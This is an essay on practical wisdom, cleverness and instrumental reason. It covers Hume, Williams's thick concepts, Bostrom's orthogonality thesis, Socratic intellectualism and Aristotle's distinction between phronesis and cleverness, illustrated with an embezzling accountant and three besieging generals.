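# Practical Wisdom, Cleverness and the Critique of Instrumental Reason

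## Means, ends and three claims about reason

Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well how to live and what to do. Philosophers since ancient Greece have contrasted it with cleverness, the ability to get whatever one wants, and have disagreed about how different the two are. In the twentieth century, Max Horkheimer and other German critics extended the argument to modern society, complaining that people had come to treat reason as a mere tool for reaching ends it cannot judge. Both disputes depend on whether a person can reason superbly towards a bad end and, if so, whether the fault lies in the person's reason or only in their character.

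Suppose an accountant decides to steal his employer's entire pension fund. He spends two years learning which transfers the auditors sample, setting up fake suppliers, testing the scheme with small sums, and preparing an innocent explanation for every entry. Nobody questions him, and he takes the pensioners' money without ever misjudging a risk or overlooking an easier route. Almost everyone will say that he did wrong. It is harder to say whether he made a mistake and, if so, where in his thinking it lies.

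An end is what someone is trying to bring about, and a means is whatever helps to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses "means" broadly to include causes of the end (flicking a switch to turn on a light), preconditions for it (registering for a conference in order to attend), and parts of it (playing one measure of a sonata). With the sonata, unlike the light switch, working out the means is also working out what the end consists in.

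A final end is something a person pursues for its own sake. Instrumental reason is reasoning that finds effective means to ends it takes as given. A person can still use it to criticise many ends, because most ends are also means to other ends. If the accountant wants the money for the sake of a quiet life, and the theft will leave him fearing arrest for thirty years, then instrumental reason gives him grounds not to steal. The example must therefore also stipulate that the theft really does serve his final end, say, to live in luxury whatever the harm to other people, in which case instrumental reason provides no objection.

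Asking what is wrong with the accountant's reasoning raises two questions, which the encyclopedia entry separates. One is whether his intentions and beliefs cohere with each other, and the other is whether he ought to do what he intends. The entry's example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are coherent. He also ought to press it if what people ought to do derives from their desires, but presumably not if it derives from what is independently valuable. Everyone in the debate can accept that the accountant is coherent too. They disagree about whether rationality requires anything more than coherence.

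### Hume's view of reason

The best-known argument that reason alone cannot move anyone to act comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In Hume's account, reason has two uses, working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovering what causes what. Neither motivates action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, and knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move a person who cares about neither. The motive has to come from a passion, such as a desire or an aversion, which reason can only direct. Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

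Hume adds an argument from truth. Beliefs can be false because they represent the world, but a passion represents nothing, so it cannot contradict anything. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not achieve their end. Even then, the fault is in the judgement, not the passion. Without such a mistake, he thinks, no passion is contrary to reason, not even a preference for "the destruction of the whole world" over a scratched finger.

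If the accountant had misread the audit schedule, Hume could have faulted his judgement. He read it correctly, so any fault in him lies outside his reason. But reason does not excuse him either, because Hume says that the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" such a preference.

Philosophers often associate Hume with instrumentalism, the view that practical reason demands only that we take suitable means to our ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether he held it. A typical instrumentalist would criticise a man who knowingly chose his own ruin against his strongest desires, but Hume says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer even one's own acknowledged lesser good. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have therefore read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, though Kieran Setiya disputes this reading.

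Hume's account also seems to get one case wrong. John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who wants to live, knows that the open window is his only way out, and sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, yet his practical thinking has failed in a way that the accountant's has not. To say so, an instrumentalist must add a requirement that Hume does not supply, that a person who intends an end should also intend the means he believes necessary. The addition is small, but it gives up the idea that only beliefs can be contrary to reason. Someone may then ask why a mismatch between end and means can be contrary to reason when an end never can. This question does not refute the instrumentalist, but he can no longer answer it simply by citing Hume.

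### Thin and thick concepts

Part of the disagreement about the accountant may be about words. Someone who calls an act bad evaluates it but says very little about what it was like, while someone who calls it cruel also describes it, since not every bad act is cruel. "Bad" expresses a thin concept and "cruel" a thick one. The terms come from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples of thick concepts include treachery, brutality and courage. He says that facts about the world guide how people apply thick concepts, so they can apply them rightly or wrongly, and that these concepts also guide action, because if an act would be treacherous, that is usually a reason not to do it.

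R. M. Hare tried to split thick concepts into a neutral description and a verdict. On his account, "cruel" picks out acts with certain features and adds that one ought not to do them. Williams objects that there may be no neutral description that picks out the same acts. To know how people would apply the word to a new case, an observer has to grasp, at least in imagination, what they care about when they use it. If Williams is right, removing the evaluation from a thick concept to make it more scientific may produce a different concept.

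Intelligence is fairly clearly a thick concept in one sense. In *Making Intelligence*, a paper on intelligence tests and machine-learning benchmarks, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) call it a term of praise that also purports to describe people's abilities. They argue that values enter as soon as a researcher decides which abilities count. Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, gives a related account of everyday usage, in which being intelligent means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the person making the judgement thinks worth solving.

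None of this yet rules out calling the accountant intelligent, since one can praise an ability and deplore its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "shrewd" among the thick concepts, and it is not odd to call an embezzler shrewd. On Curry's account, a detective who thinks the puzzle of beating an audit is well worth solving can presumably arrest the accountant and still call him intelligent.

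The conclusion about the accountant would change only if "intelligence" were thick in a more demanding way, so that calling someone intelligent implied that he was good at telling which ends are worth pursuing. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) proposes such a conception, on which the ability to determine what goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. Calling a concept of intelligence "thin" here means only that it implies nothing about which ends are good. This stretches Williams's term, since such a concept still describes a great deal.

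### The orthogonality thesis

The most explicit modern use of the thin concept is in a claim about artificial minds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal. On this view, a machine of enormous intelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

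Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something "normatively thicker", and he illustrates the difference with an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that "intelligent" means in the thesis.

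Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs about right and wrong move anyone who holds them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He also grants some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy.

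### Separability, dependence and inclusion

People who agree on every fact about the accountant's plan can still give three different accounts of him.

The separability claim is that someone can reason excellently about means without having good ends, so wisdom is a further excellence. On this account, the accountant lacks nothing as a reasoner. Aristotle called his ability *deinotes*, or cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. A single real case would establish the first half of the claim, but the second half needs more. Wisdom is certainly something beyond skill with means. It is something beyond *reason*, however, only if reason is just skill with means, and the accountant's success cannot show that.

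According to the dependence claim, bad ends or bad character damage the ability to reason. Someone who holds it will suspect that the story is too tidy. Greed makes people overrate their chances, a man who deceives everyone around him gets no honest advice, and contempt for the pensioners may lead him to underestimate the one who reads the accounts. The claim is causal and comes in degrees. In a mild form, vice usually makes people somewhat worse at planning, but a rare brilliant fraudster can still exist, so separability still holds. In a strict form, no such fraudster has ever existed or could exist. Both forms are compatible with Hume's account of reason, because a passion that reason cannot condemn may still distort a calculation.

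Those who hold the inclusion claim say that judging ends well is part of reason or intelligence. They can accept the whole story, including that the plan had no flaw and that greed did the accountant no harm. But he also had to decide whether luxury at the pensioners' expense was worth having, and on their view he reasoned badly in deciding that it was. So the inclusion claim does not require the dependence claim, and it is compatible with the first half of separability but contradicts the second. It does require an account of how judgements about final ends can be correct or mistaken. Without one, calling the accountant unreasonable only expresses disapproval of him.

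The same evidence can be more relevant to one claim than to another. For example, a large study of convicted and unconvicted fraudsters could support or weaken the dependence claim, but it would have little bearing on the inclusion claim.

Separability is consistent with the orthogonality thesis but is a much weaker claim. One gifted embezzler shows that a human being can plan well for a selfish purpose, but that is far from showing that a mind far more intelligent than any human could care only about paperclips.

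A believer in inclusion can accept Bostrom's thesis, because he stipulates a meaning of "intelligence" that excludes the thick sense. The two would conflict only if the thesis used the word in that sense, and then the thesis would be false, since an agent with a worthless final goal would by definition fall short of the highest intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat Bostrom's thesis as another name for what they call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. That seems to conflate a definition with a claim about possibility, since one could define intelligence as skill with means and still find that certain goals ruin the skill.

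Their remaining dispute is about which concept to use. Bostrom wants the one most relevant to predicting what powerful systems would do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that the purely instrumental concept leads people to build machines that pursue their designers' goals without being able to question them. Both are good reasons for choosing a concept, and both could be right. Other writers contest the thesis itself, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) answers two of them by proposing to count all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

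Dependence can contradict the thesis without any change in the meaning of words, but only if it is strict enough to rule out some combinations of intelligence and goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong explains how strict it would have to be. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for it to handle. Anyone who denies this narrower thesis has to name a goal that no efficient agent could have. Armstrong argues that this commits them to saying that a society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal, and that no training or evolution would produce one. The observation that thieves tend to deceive themselves is a far weaker claim.

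There is some middle ground between the mild and the strict forms. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment, from a weak version, on which each such pair is compatible in some environment. If no one in a small town where everyone compares notes could remain both a fraudster and a good reasoner, that would count against the strong version but not the weak one, because a fraudster who reasons well might still do very well in a large city.

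*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a claim of the dependence kind. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". That may well be true of organisms, and it may be a reason to think some minds are much more likely than others. But Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, including minds that did not evolve, and a fact about how animals became intelligent does not settle that.

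## Socrates: virtue as knowledge

Socrates, who taught in Athens in the fifth century BC, would have said that the embezzling accountant was mistaken about what was good for him. Socrates left no philosophical writings, so the arguments come from the dialogues of his follower Plato, in which a character named Socrates questions other people. Scholars dispute how closely the character resembles the man. Here, "Socrates" means the character.

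Socratic intellectualism is the view that virtue is a kind of knowledge. It goes with the claim that no one does wrong voluntarily. As Hannan (2021) points out in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, neither claim contradicts itself, and people call them paradoxes because they seem so obviously false. Put together from several dialogues, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone desires what is good for them.
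2. Doing wrong is bad for the person who does it.
3. Nothing, such as pleasure or fear, can overpower the desire for the good in someone who knows what is best.
4. So anyone who does wrong has misjudged what is good.
5. So a person who knows what is good will act well, and knowledge is enough for virtue.

The argument about desire is in Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation). Meno, a young nobleman, insists that some people desire bad things. Socrates asks whether these people think the things are good. If they do, they want something good and have picked the wrong object. If they instead know that the things are bad and that bad things harm whoever gets them, they expect to be harmed and, to that extent, miserable. Meno agrees that nobody wants to be miserable, and he gives up his claim.

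"Bad" in this exchange means bad for the person who gets it. The accountant could accept every step of the argument, since he knows that the theft is bad for the pensioners but thinks it excellent for himself. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer.

### The tyrant's lack of power

In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), a teacher of rhetoric named Polus admires tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates replies that tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities. They do whatever they think best, he says, but practically nothing that they wish.

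Socrates argues that people wish for the ends of their actions, not the means. People who swallow medicine wish to be healthy, and merchants who risk a sea voyage wish to be rich. A tyrant likewise kills or banishes people because he thinks he will be better off. If he is wrong, he has done what he thought best but failed to get what he wished for. Polus has already agreed that power is good for whoever has it, so an ability that harms its owner is not power.

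This makes "power" a thick word. The tyrant has plenty of power in the ordinary sense. But the argument does not depend wholly on the word, because Socrates also claims that the tyrant has chosen bad means to his own end. Socrates does not need reason to judge between final ends, because he thinks everyone has the same one, their own good. Even Hume allows that a person's judgement is at fault when he chooses means that will not achieve his end. If Socrates is right about desire, the accountant's final end was a good life, and he wrongly took luxury to be one.

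Plato has Polus offer the counterexample of Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia, who took the throne by murdering his uncle, his cousin and a brother of about seven. In Polus's account, Archelaus drowned the boy in a well, then told the boy's mother that her son had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus finds it absurd to call so successful a man wretched.

Socrates gets Polus to admit that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. They agree that one thing is more shameful than another because it is more painful or more harmful. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful, and therefore worse. Polus never asks who is harmed. They had agreed that a body can be beautiful because it delights people who look at it, so an act might equally be shameful because it harms others. The murder in the well could be shameful only because it harmed the boy, and Archelaus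 could still be as happy as he looks.

Socrates has another reason for thinking Archelaus wretched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, he holds that wrong actions harm the soul, and that virtue is to the soul what health is to the body. This reason is more promising, but it is a substantial claim about what makes a human life go well. Socrates has to establish it before he can show that Archelaus or the accountant is making an error.

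### The art of measurement

Even if wrongdoing is bad for wrongdoers, they might know this and do it anyway. Most people think this happens all the time. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates says they believe that passion, pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. He and Protagoras, a famous paid teacher of virtue, set out to show that this view is wrong.

Socrates first suggests that when people call pleasures such as overeating or drinking bad, they mean that these lead to disease and poverty, which are painful. When they call surgery or military training good although it hurts, they mean that it leads to health or safety, which are pleasant. So they have no standard of good and bad except pleasure and pain. But then "he did what was bad because pleasure overcame him" amounts to "he did what was bad because the good overcame him", which is ridiculous. It can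 only mean that he accepted a larger evil to get a smaller good. Socrates explains how someone could make such a poor exchange by comparing it with eyesight, since the same object looks larger when it is near.

Suppose a man can spend his money on a drinking party on Friday, for 6 units of pleasure, or on a trip to the coast the following Monday, for 10. Plato offers no formula for how distance shrinks a pleasure, so assume each one looks as large as its true size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On the Sunday before, the party is five days away and looks like 6/6, or 1. The trip is eight days away and looks like 10/9, or about 1.1, so he plans to take the trip. By Friday evening the party looks like its full 6, while the trip, still three days away, looks like 10/4, or 2.5, so he spends the money on the party and regrets it on Monday.

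Socrates says that an "art of measurement", which corrects for distance, would save people from such reversals. A man who had it would compare 10 with 6 on both days and take the trip. Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance. Socrates then extends the account to fear, arguing that cowards are wrong about what is dreadful, so courage is knowledge of what is and is not dreadful. Protagoras, who had said that very ignorant men can be very brave, goes silent.

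The argument seems to depend on equating the good with pleasure, which Socrates rejects elsewhere. Some scholars think he is only drawing out what Protagoras would have to accept. Hannan finds a parallel argument in the text that would work for any conception of the good life, but it would presumably still need a common scale. If keeping a promise to a friend and getting drunk are good in different ways, a man could know that the promise matters more and still want something that keeping it would not give him. If the two options offer 10 and 6 units of the same thing, it is harder to see why he would be drawn to the smaller one.

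Socrates also assumes that the man on Friday evening has misjudged the size of a pleasure. But the man might know exactly how large later pleasures will be and care less about them the further off they are. That preference would be strange, like the indifference to pain on future Tuesdays that Parfit describes, but measuring more accurately would not remove it.

### Weakness of will

Weakness of will, or *akrasia*, is acting against one's better judgement. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' denial that it occurs "plainly contradicts the observed facts". He asks what sort of ignorance weak-willed people act from, if they do act from ignorance, since before the temptation arrives they do not think they ought to give in.

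Aristotle's own answer is to distinguish having knowledge from using it. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone without recognizing that the food in front of him is dry. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in an even weaker sense, and Aristotle thinks that strong appetite or anger puts people in a similar condition. They may say the right things, but this doesn't show that they grasp them at the time, since even a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Someone may accept a rule against tasting sweets but also believe that sweet things are pleasant and see that this thing is sweet. Appetite then makes the thought of pleasure the active one, and he eats.

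Aristotle then concedes part of Socrates' view. He says that passion drags about the perceptual grasp of the particular case, not knowledge in the full sense, so the position Socrates wanted "actually seems to result". The concession is only partial because Aristotle changes the order of causes. For Socrates, a mistake about size explains why the man goes to the party. Aristotle thinks appetite comes first and puts the man's knowledge out of use, in which case the man may need better habits more than better information.

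Some cases fit neither account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes J. L. Austin's story of a dinner with exactly one segment of ice cream for each person, at which he takes two. He does not snatch or lose control of himself. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he writes. His behaviour does not suggest that he is like a drunk reciting poetry or that he has miscounted the segments.

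Socrates could reply that he sets a high standard for knowledge, and that anyone who acts like this does not really know what is best. But he also says that no one who even *thinks* another available action is better will fail to do it, and a high standard for knowledge cannot defend a claim about belief. Aristotle adds that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. Also, if acting badly is the only evidence of ignorance, no case could ever count against the theory. The measurement account can at least be tested. We could ask the man on Friday evening which outing will give him more pleasure, and let him bet on the answer. If he bets on the trip and still goes to the party, a mistaken estimate does not explain his choice.

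Some people probably would do this. If so, knowledge of the good is not enough for virtue, though it may still be necessary, and mismeasurement may still explain much ordinary folly.

### The skilled wrongdoer

If virtue is knowledge, it should resemble other kinds of expertise, and experts can misuse what they know. In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (1926 translation), Socrates asks the sophist Hippias who would be best at giving false answers when asked what three times seven hundred is. An ignorant man who tried to lie might give the right answer by accident, but Hippias, who is good at arithmetic, could give a wrong one every time. Similarly, a runner who goes slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot go any faster, and a doctor who harms patients deliberately knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake.

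Socrates then applies this to justice. If justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, the more capable soul is more just, and it is also the one that does wrong voluntarily when it does wrong at all. So the person who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias cannot accept this conclusion, and Socrates says that he cannot accept it either.

On a common reading, the words "if there be such a man" resolve the puzzle, because Socrates believes there is no such man. Hannan thinks this is backwards. On her account, Socrates is not yet committed to the claim that no one does wrong voluntarily, and the puzzle gives Plato a reason to adopt it and to look for a kind of knowledge that, unlike a craft, nobody could misuse. As she describes it, Aristotle responds in the *Eudemian Ethics* by denying that virtue is the sort of knowledge that people can misuse, and he treats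 practical wisdom as something different.

Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, holds that the just man refuses to commit injustice because he does not want to. This is a natural explanation of why an honest bookkeeper who knows exactly how to rob the pension fund does not do it. But it implies that he and a bookkeeper who does rob it differ in what they desire, and in the *Meno* Socrates says that no man is better than another in desiring the good. To keep both claims, Socrates has to say that the dishonest bookkeeper would not want to steal if he knew what stealing would do to him.

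Plato grants that the wicked can be quite intelligent. In the *Republic* (1930 translation), Socrates says that education turns the soul towards what it should be looking at, rather than putting sight into blind eyes. He says the capacity for thought never loses its strength, and is useful or harmful depending on where it is directed. His example is men whom people call bad but smart. They see well but use their sight for evil ends, so the better they see, the more harm they do.

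This is the separability claim as applied to cleverness. Plato does not think that such men are wise, though, because he also says that anyone who is to act wisely must have seen the good, and they are looking the other way. So he can hold that a wicked person can think sharply but cannot know the good. The remedy has changed as well. Socrates says that the pleasures of food and the like weigh the soul down and turn its sight downwards, and that someone would have had to strike these weights off from childhood, so an accurate table of pleasures and pains would not be enough. The *Republic* also divides the soul into parts, whereas the Socrates of the shorter dialogues treats it as a unity, and a divided soul leaves more room for desire to oppose knowledge.

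### Without the desire for the good

"Everyone desires the good" can mean that whatever people desire seems good to them in some way. That may be true, but it is too weak for Socrates, since luxury seemed good to the accountant. To show that the tyrant does not do what he wishes, Socrates needs the stronger claim that people want what is *really* good for them, whatever that turns out to be, more than anything else. The *Meno* argument does not establish this. Perhaps nobody wants misery for its own sake, but a man may knowingly accept a miserable life to get revenge.

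The encyclopedia's entry on weakness of will sets out two principles from Donald Davidson that clarify the role of desire. If people judge one action better than another, they want to do it more. If they want to do it more and believe themselves free to do either, they will do it if they intentionally do either. Together these imply that nobody intentionally does what they judge to be worse. Davidson accepts both principles but still makes room for weakness of will, by distinguishing the judgement that an action is better, all things considered, from the judgement that it is simply better. If an agent knows which action is best but this does not make her want to do it more, nothing follows about what she will do. Michael Bratman compares such a case with deliberating about what would be chic, which matters only to people who care about being chic. He thinks it would be a serious mistake to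 describe human deliberation about the good in general this way, but the description fits someone who does not care about doing what is best.

If this agent has the art of measurement, she sees on Friday evening that the trip is worth 10 and the party 6, and distance doesn't distort her judgment. If she wants the greater pleasure, she will reliably choose the trip. If she wants the man to have the lesser one, she can use the same figures to steer him to the party, and she will make fewer mistakes than someone who cannot measure. This is the *Hippias Minor* puzzle again. The art of measurement was less open to misuse than arithmetic only on the assumption that everyone who has it wants the larger amount for themselves.

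Socrates assumes that people do not go after what they think bad, and he presents this as a fact about them. He says that doing so is "not in human nature, apparently". Perhaps he is right about nearly everyone, but in that case knowledge produces virtue only when combined with a desire that does not come from knowledge.

A defender of Socrates might instead say that someone unmoved by the good does not really know that it is good. R. M. Hare similarly thinks that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves telling oneself to do it. He thinks a person who says "I ought to" and does nothing, though able to act, is only reporting what other people would say. On this view, knowledge of the good always moves whoever has it, so someone who is indifferent to the good is ignorant by definition. But calling her ignorant would not make her any worse at planning, and she may still be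 able to answer every question about what is good for people as accurately as Socrates could and predict their regrets better than they can.

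## Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

Socrates needed a kind of knowledge that nobody could misuse, but the art of measurement turned out to be open to misuse. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, thought that such knowledge existed and that only a good person could have it. He called it practical wisdom, or *phronesis*. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes it from several other ways of thinking well, including cleverness, which both good and bad people can have.

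Aristotle starts by asking whom people call practically wise. They are people who deliberate well about what is good for them, and about the good life in general rather than only health or strength. His example is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for human beings generally. Aristotle concludes that practical wisdom is "a true and reasoned state of capacity to act" where human good and bad are concerned. The word "true" excludes someone whose view of how to live is consistent and carefully argued but false.

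### Science, craft and good deliberation

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from scientific knowledge, because science in his sense proves things that could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. Practical wisdom also requires a grasp of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. Since only experience makes people familiar with particulars, Aristotle thinks the young can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise. He says even the philosopher Thales knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to his own advantage, so a brilliant person can lack practical wisdom without being wicked.

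Practical wisdom is not a craft either. A builder works for the sake of a house, which is separate from the building of it, whereas acting well is its own end. Aristotle adds a test that recalls the *Hippias Minor*: in a craft, "voluntary error is not so bad as involuntary", but in practical wisdom it is worse. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose, to see whether the class will notice, spells better than one who doesn't know the word. But a man who sees that he ought to visit a dying friend and deliberately stays at home does not show practical wisdom by doing so. The test suggests that Socrates was wrong in that dialogue to treat justice like running or arithmetic, though it doesn't yet explain why wisdom differs from a craft in this way.

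In chapter 9 of Book 6, Aristotle asks what it is to deliberate well. He concludes that it must be some kind of correctness in thinking. It can't be knowledge, since people don't look for an answer they already know, and it can't be guesswork, which is quick and involves no reasoning. But a clever bad man will get what he set out to get, so in one sense he will have deliberated correctly, although he will have "got for himself a great evil". Aristotle doesn't call this deliberating well, because deliberating well is a good thing. He also excludes people who reach the right result from a false premise, such as a father who gives his child the right medicine because he misread two labels, and people who take too long.

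Aristotle allows that someone can deliberate well about how to reach a particular end. The embezzling accountant therefore deliberated well about how to empty a pension fund, but not well without qualification. Hume could agree, and treat this as a difference between two uses of the word "well". Aristotle means more than that, because he thinks human life has an end without qualification, which people can get wrong. He also assumes, much as Socrates did, that the clever bad man has harmed *himself*, but chapter 9 contains no argument for this.

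### The definition of cleverness

Aristotle defines cleverness in Book 6, chapter 12 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1144a23–29) as the capacity to do whatever leads to the target one has set, and to hit it. If the target is noble, the capacity deserves praise. If the target is bad, he calls the same capacity *panourgia*, which translators have rendered as "mere smartness" and, in an older version, "the power of the villain".

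The Greek word for cleverness, *deinotes*, was derogatory. Juan Piñeros Glasscock's *Reason in Action in Aristotle* (2019) quotes a speaker in an Athenian trial who asks the court to attribute anything he says well to truthfulness rather than *deinotes*. Aristotle drops the negative connotation and uses a separate word for cleverness in the service of bad ends, which leaves *deinotes* as a thin concept.

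Aristotle says that practical wisdom requires cleverness but is distinct from it. A kind man whose plans always go wrong is therefore not practically wise. In Book 7, Aristotle adds that cleverness and practical wisdom are close in their reasoning but differ in their purpose.

### Three generals at one siege

Aristotle says that the end of strategy is victory. Suppose the people of a walled town have carried off two hundred citizens of a neighbouring city, whose general must take the town before winter to free them. He dams the stream that fills its cisterns, holds the only road through the hills, and times his assault for the week when the town's hired archers go home unpaid. Now suppose a different general makes exactly the same plan, but wants the town's silver mine and is using the captives as an excuse. An expert who studied the two plans could not tell which general made which. Both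 generals are clever, and they are equally good at deliberating about how to win.

The two generals will act differently when the situation changes. If the town offers on the tenth day to release every captive, the just general can accept and go home, while the other has to find a reason to refuse. They may differ even earlier, because thirst will kill the town's children before it kills the soldiers on the walls. The just general has to ask whether a rescue carried out this way would still be the just act he intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* makes the same point about someone who aims to resolve a conflict justly. He has to work out what justice consists in under the circumstances, which is not a purely instrumental question.

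Daniel Russell divides decision-making into three parts, which Drefcinski (2025) sets out in *Aristotle's Attainable and Attributable Phronimos* (a *phronimos* is a practically wise person). Someone starts with an indeterminate end, makes it determinate for the situation, and then finds effective means to it. The general who wants silver also has to make his end determinate by deciding whether he wants the mine itself or only a yearly tribute, but he doesn't have to ask what would be just or kind.

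Practical wisdom requires more than cleverness and a good target, as a third general shows. He is a mercenary who will free the captives for a fee, and would have worked for the town if it had offered more. His target is noble, so by Aristotle's definition his cleverness deserves praise, but he is not wise. Piñeros Glasscock describes such cases using Sarah Broadie's distinction between guiding and defining ends. A guiding end is specific enough to act on, such as freeing these captives, and a defining end is the more general one behind it, such as justice or money. The mercenary has the right guiding end for the wrong reason.

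### Why wisdom requires goodness

Aristotle's argument that the clever but bad general cannot be wise depends on his view of how thought leads to action. In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, a short work on how animals move, he compares this process to a syllogism, an argument in which two premises yield a conclusion. In his example, a man thinks that he needs a covering and that a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat, and this action is the conclusion. The premises are of two kinds, concerning what is good and what is possible.

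Scholars call this the practical syllogism, though Aristotle never uses the phrase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he uses it there to illustrate how seeing a desired object sets any animal in motion, and not to describe how people deliberate, as readers have traditionally supposed. Appetite supplies "I want to drink", the senses supply "this is drink", and the animal drinks. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, however, Aristotle clearly has human reasoning in mind when he says that syllogisms about what to do start from a premise about what is best. His argument, at 1144a29–b1, is roughly this:

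1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of the end, of the form "what is best is such and such".
2. The true view of the end is evident only to a good person, because wickedness distorts people and deceives them about the starting points of action.
3. A practically wise person reasons from the true view of the end.
4. So it is "impossible to be practically wise without being good".

Aristotle doesn't state step 3 in this passage, but it follows from his definition of practical wisdom as a *true* state. The conclusion then follows from steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is the controversial one, and Aristotle prepares for it in chapter 5 of *Book 6*, where he says that pleasure and pain distort only judgements about what to do, and not, for example, the judgement that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles. So the general who wants silver can still calculate the slope of a siege ramp.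 Whether vice has this selective effect is partly an empirical question.

He could presumably also find out what good people aim at by asking them, and then write an excellent essay on justice. Aristotle's remark that the young have no conviction about the first principles that come from experience, and "merely use the proper language", suggests one reply. The syllogism suggests another, because in the examples from *De Motu Animalium* the premise about the good expresses a desire. Someone who knows all about justice but doesn't want it will start her reasoning about what to do from something else. This would apply to the indifferent agent who has mastered Socrates' art of measurement. This reply also makes step 2 easier to defend, since we would expect only people who care about justice to reason from it. But Aristotle says that wicked people are *deceived*, and it takes a further argument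 to show that someone who lacks a desire has made a mistake.

Step 2 also excludes everyone who is not good, but Aristotle's reason for it applies only to the wicked, and weak-willed people are not wicked. In Book 7, he compares the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked person to one that uses bad laws. The weak-willed person chooses well but fails to act on the choice, so he is only "half-wicked", and he seems to have the right end in view. Aristotle needs a separate reason to deny that this person is wise, and the one he gives is that practical wisdom includes being able to act on what one knows.

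This still leaves the self-controlled man, who longs to run away, sees that he ought to stay, and stays. He isn't deceived, and he does act. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that the end must appear to the virtuous person in a special way that isn't available even to others who have a good aim. That may be what Aristotle means, but he doesn't explain the special way in this passage.

The argument in chapter 12 relies on Aristotle's separate argument that happiness consists in virtuous activity, so it is no stronger than that account of happiness. Without that account, the argument might seem circular, because Aristotle calls the good person a "standard and measure" of the truth about what to do. If "the true end" just meant "whatever good people aim at", step 2 would be trivial.

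### Natural virtue and full virtue

In chapter 13, Aristotle says that practical wisdom stands to cleverness as full virtue stands to natural virtue. Natural virtue is a disposition that people are born with. Some children and animals are naturally bold or fair-minded, but without understanding these qualities can do harm. Aristotle compares this to a strong man who cannot see and falls all the harder when he stumbles. For example, a naturally brave soldier may charge when he ought to wait. If he acquires practical wisdom, his courage becomes full virtue.

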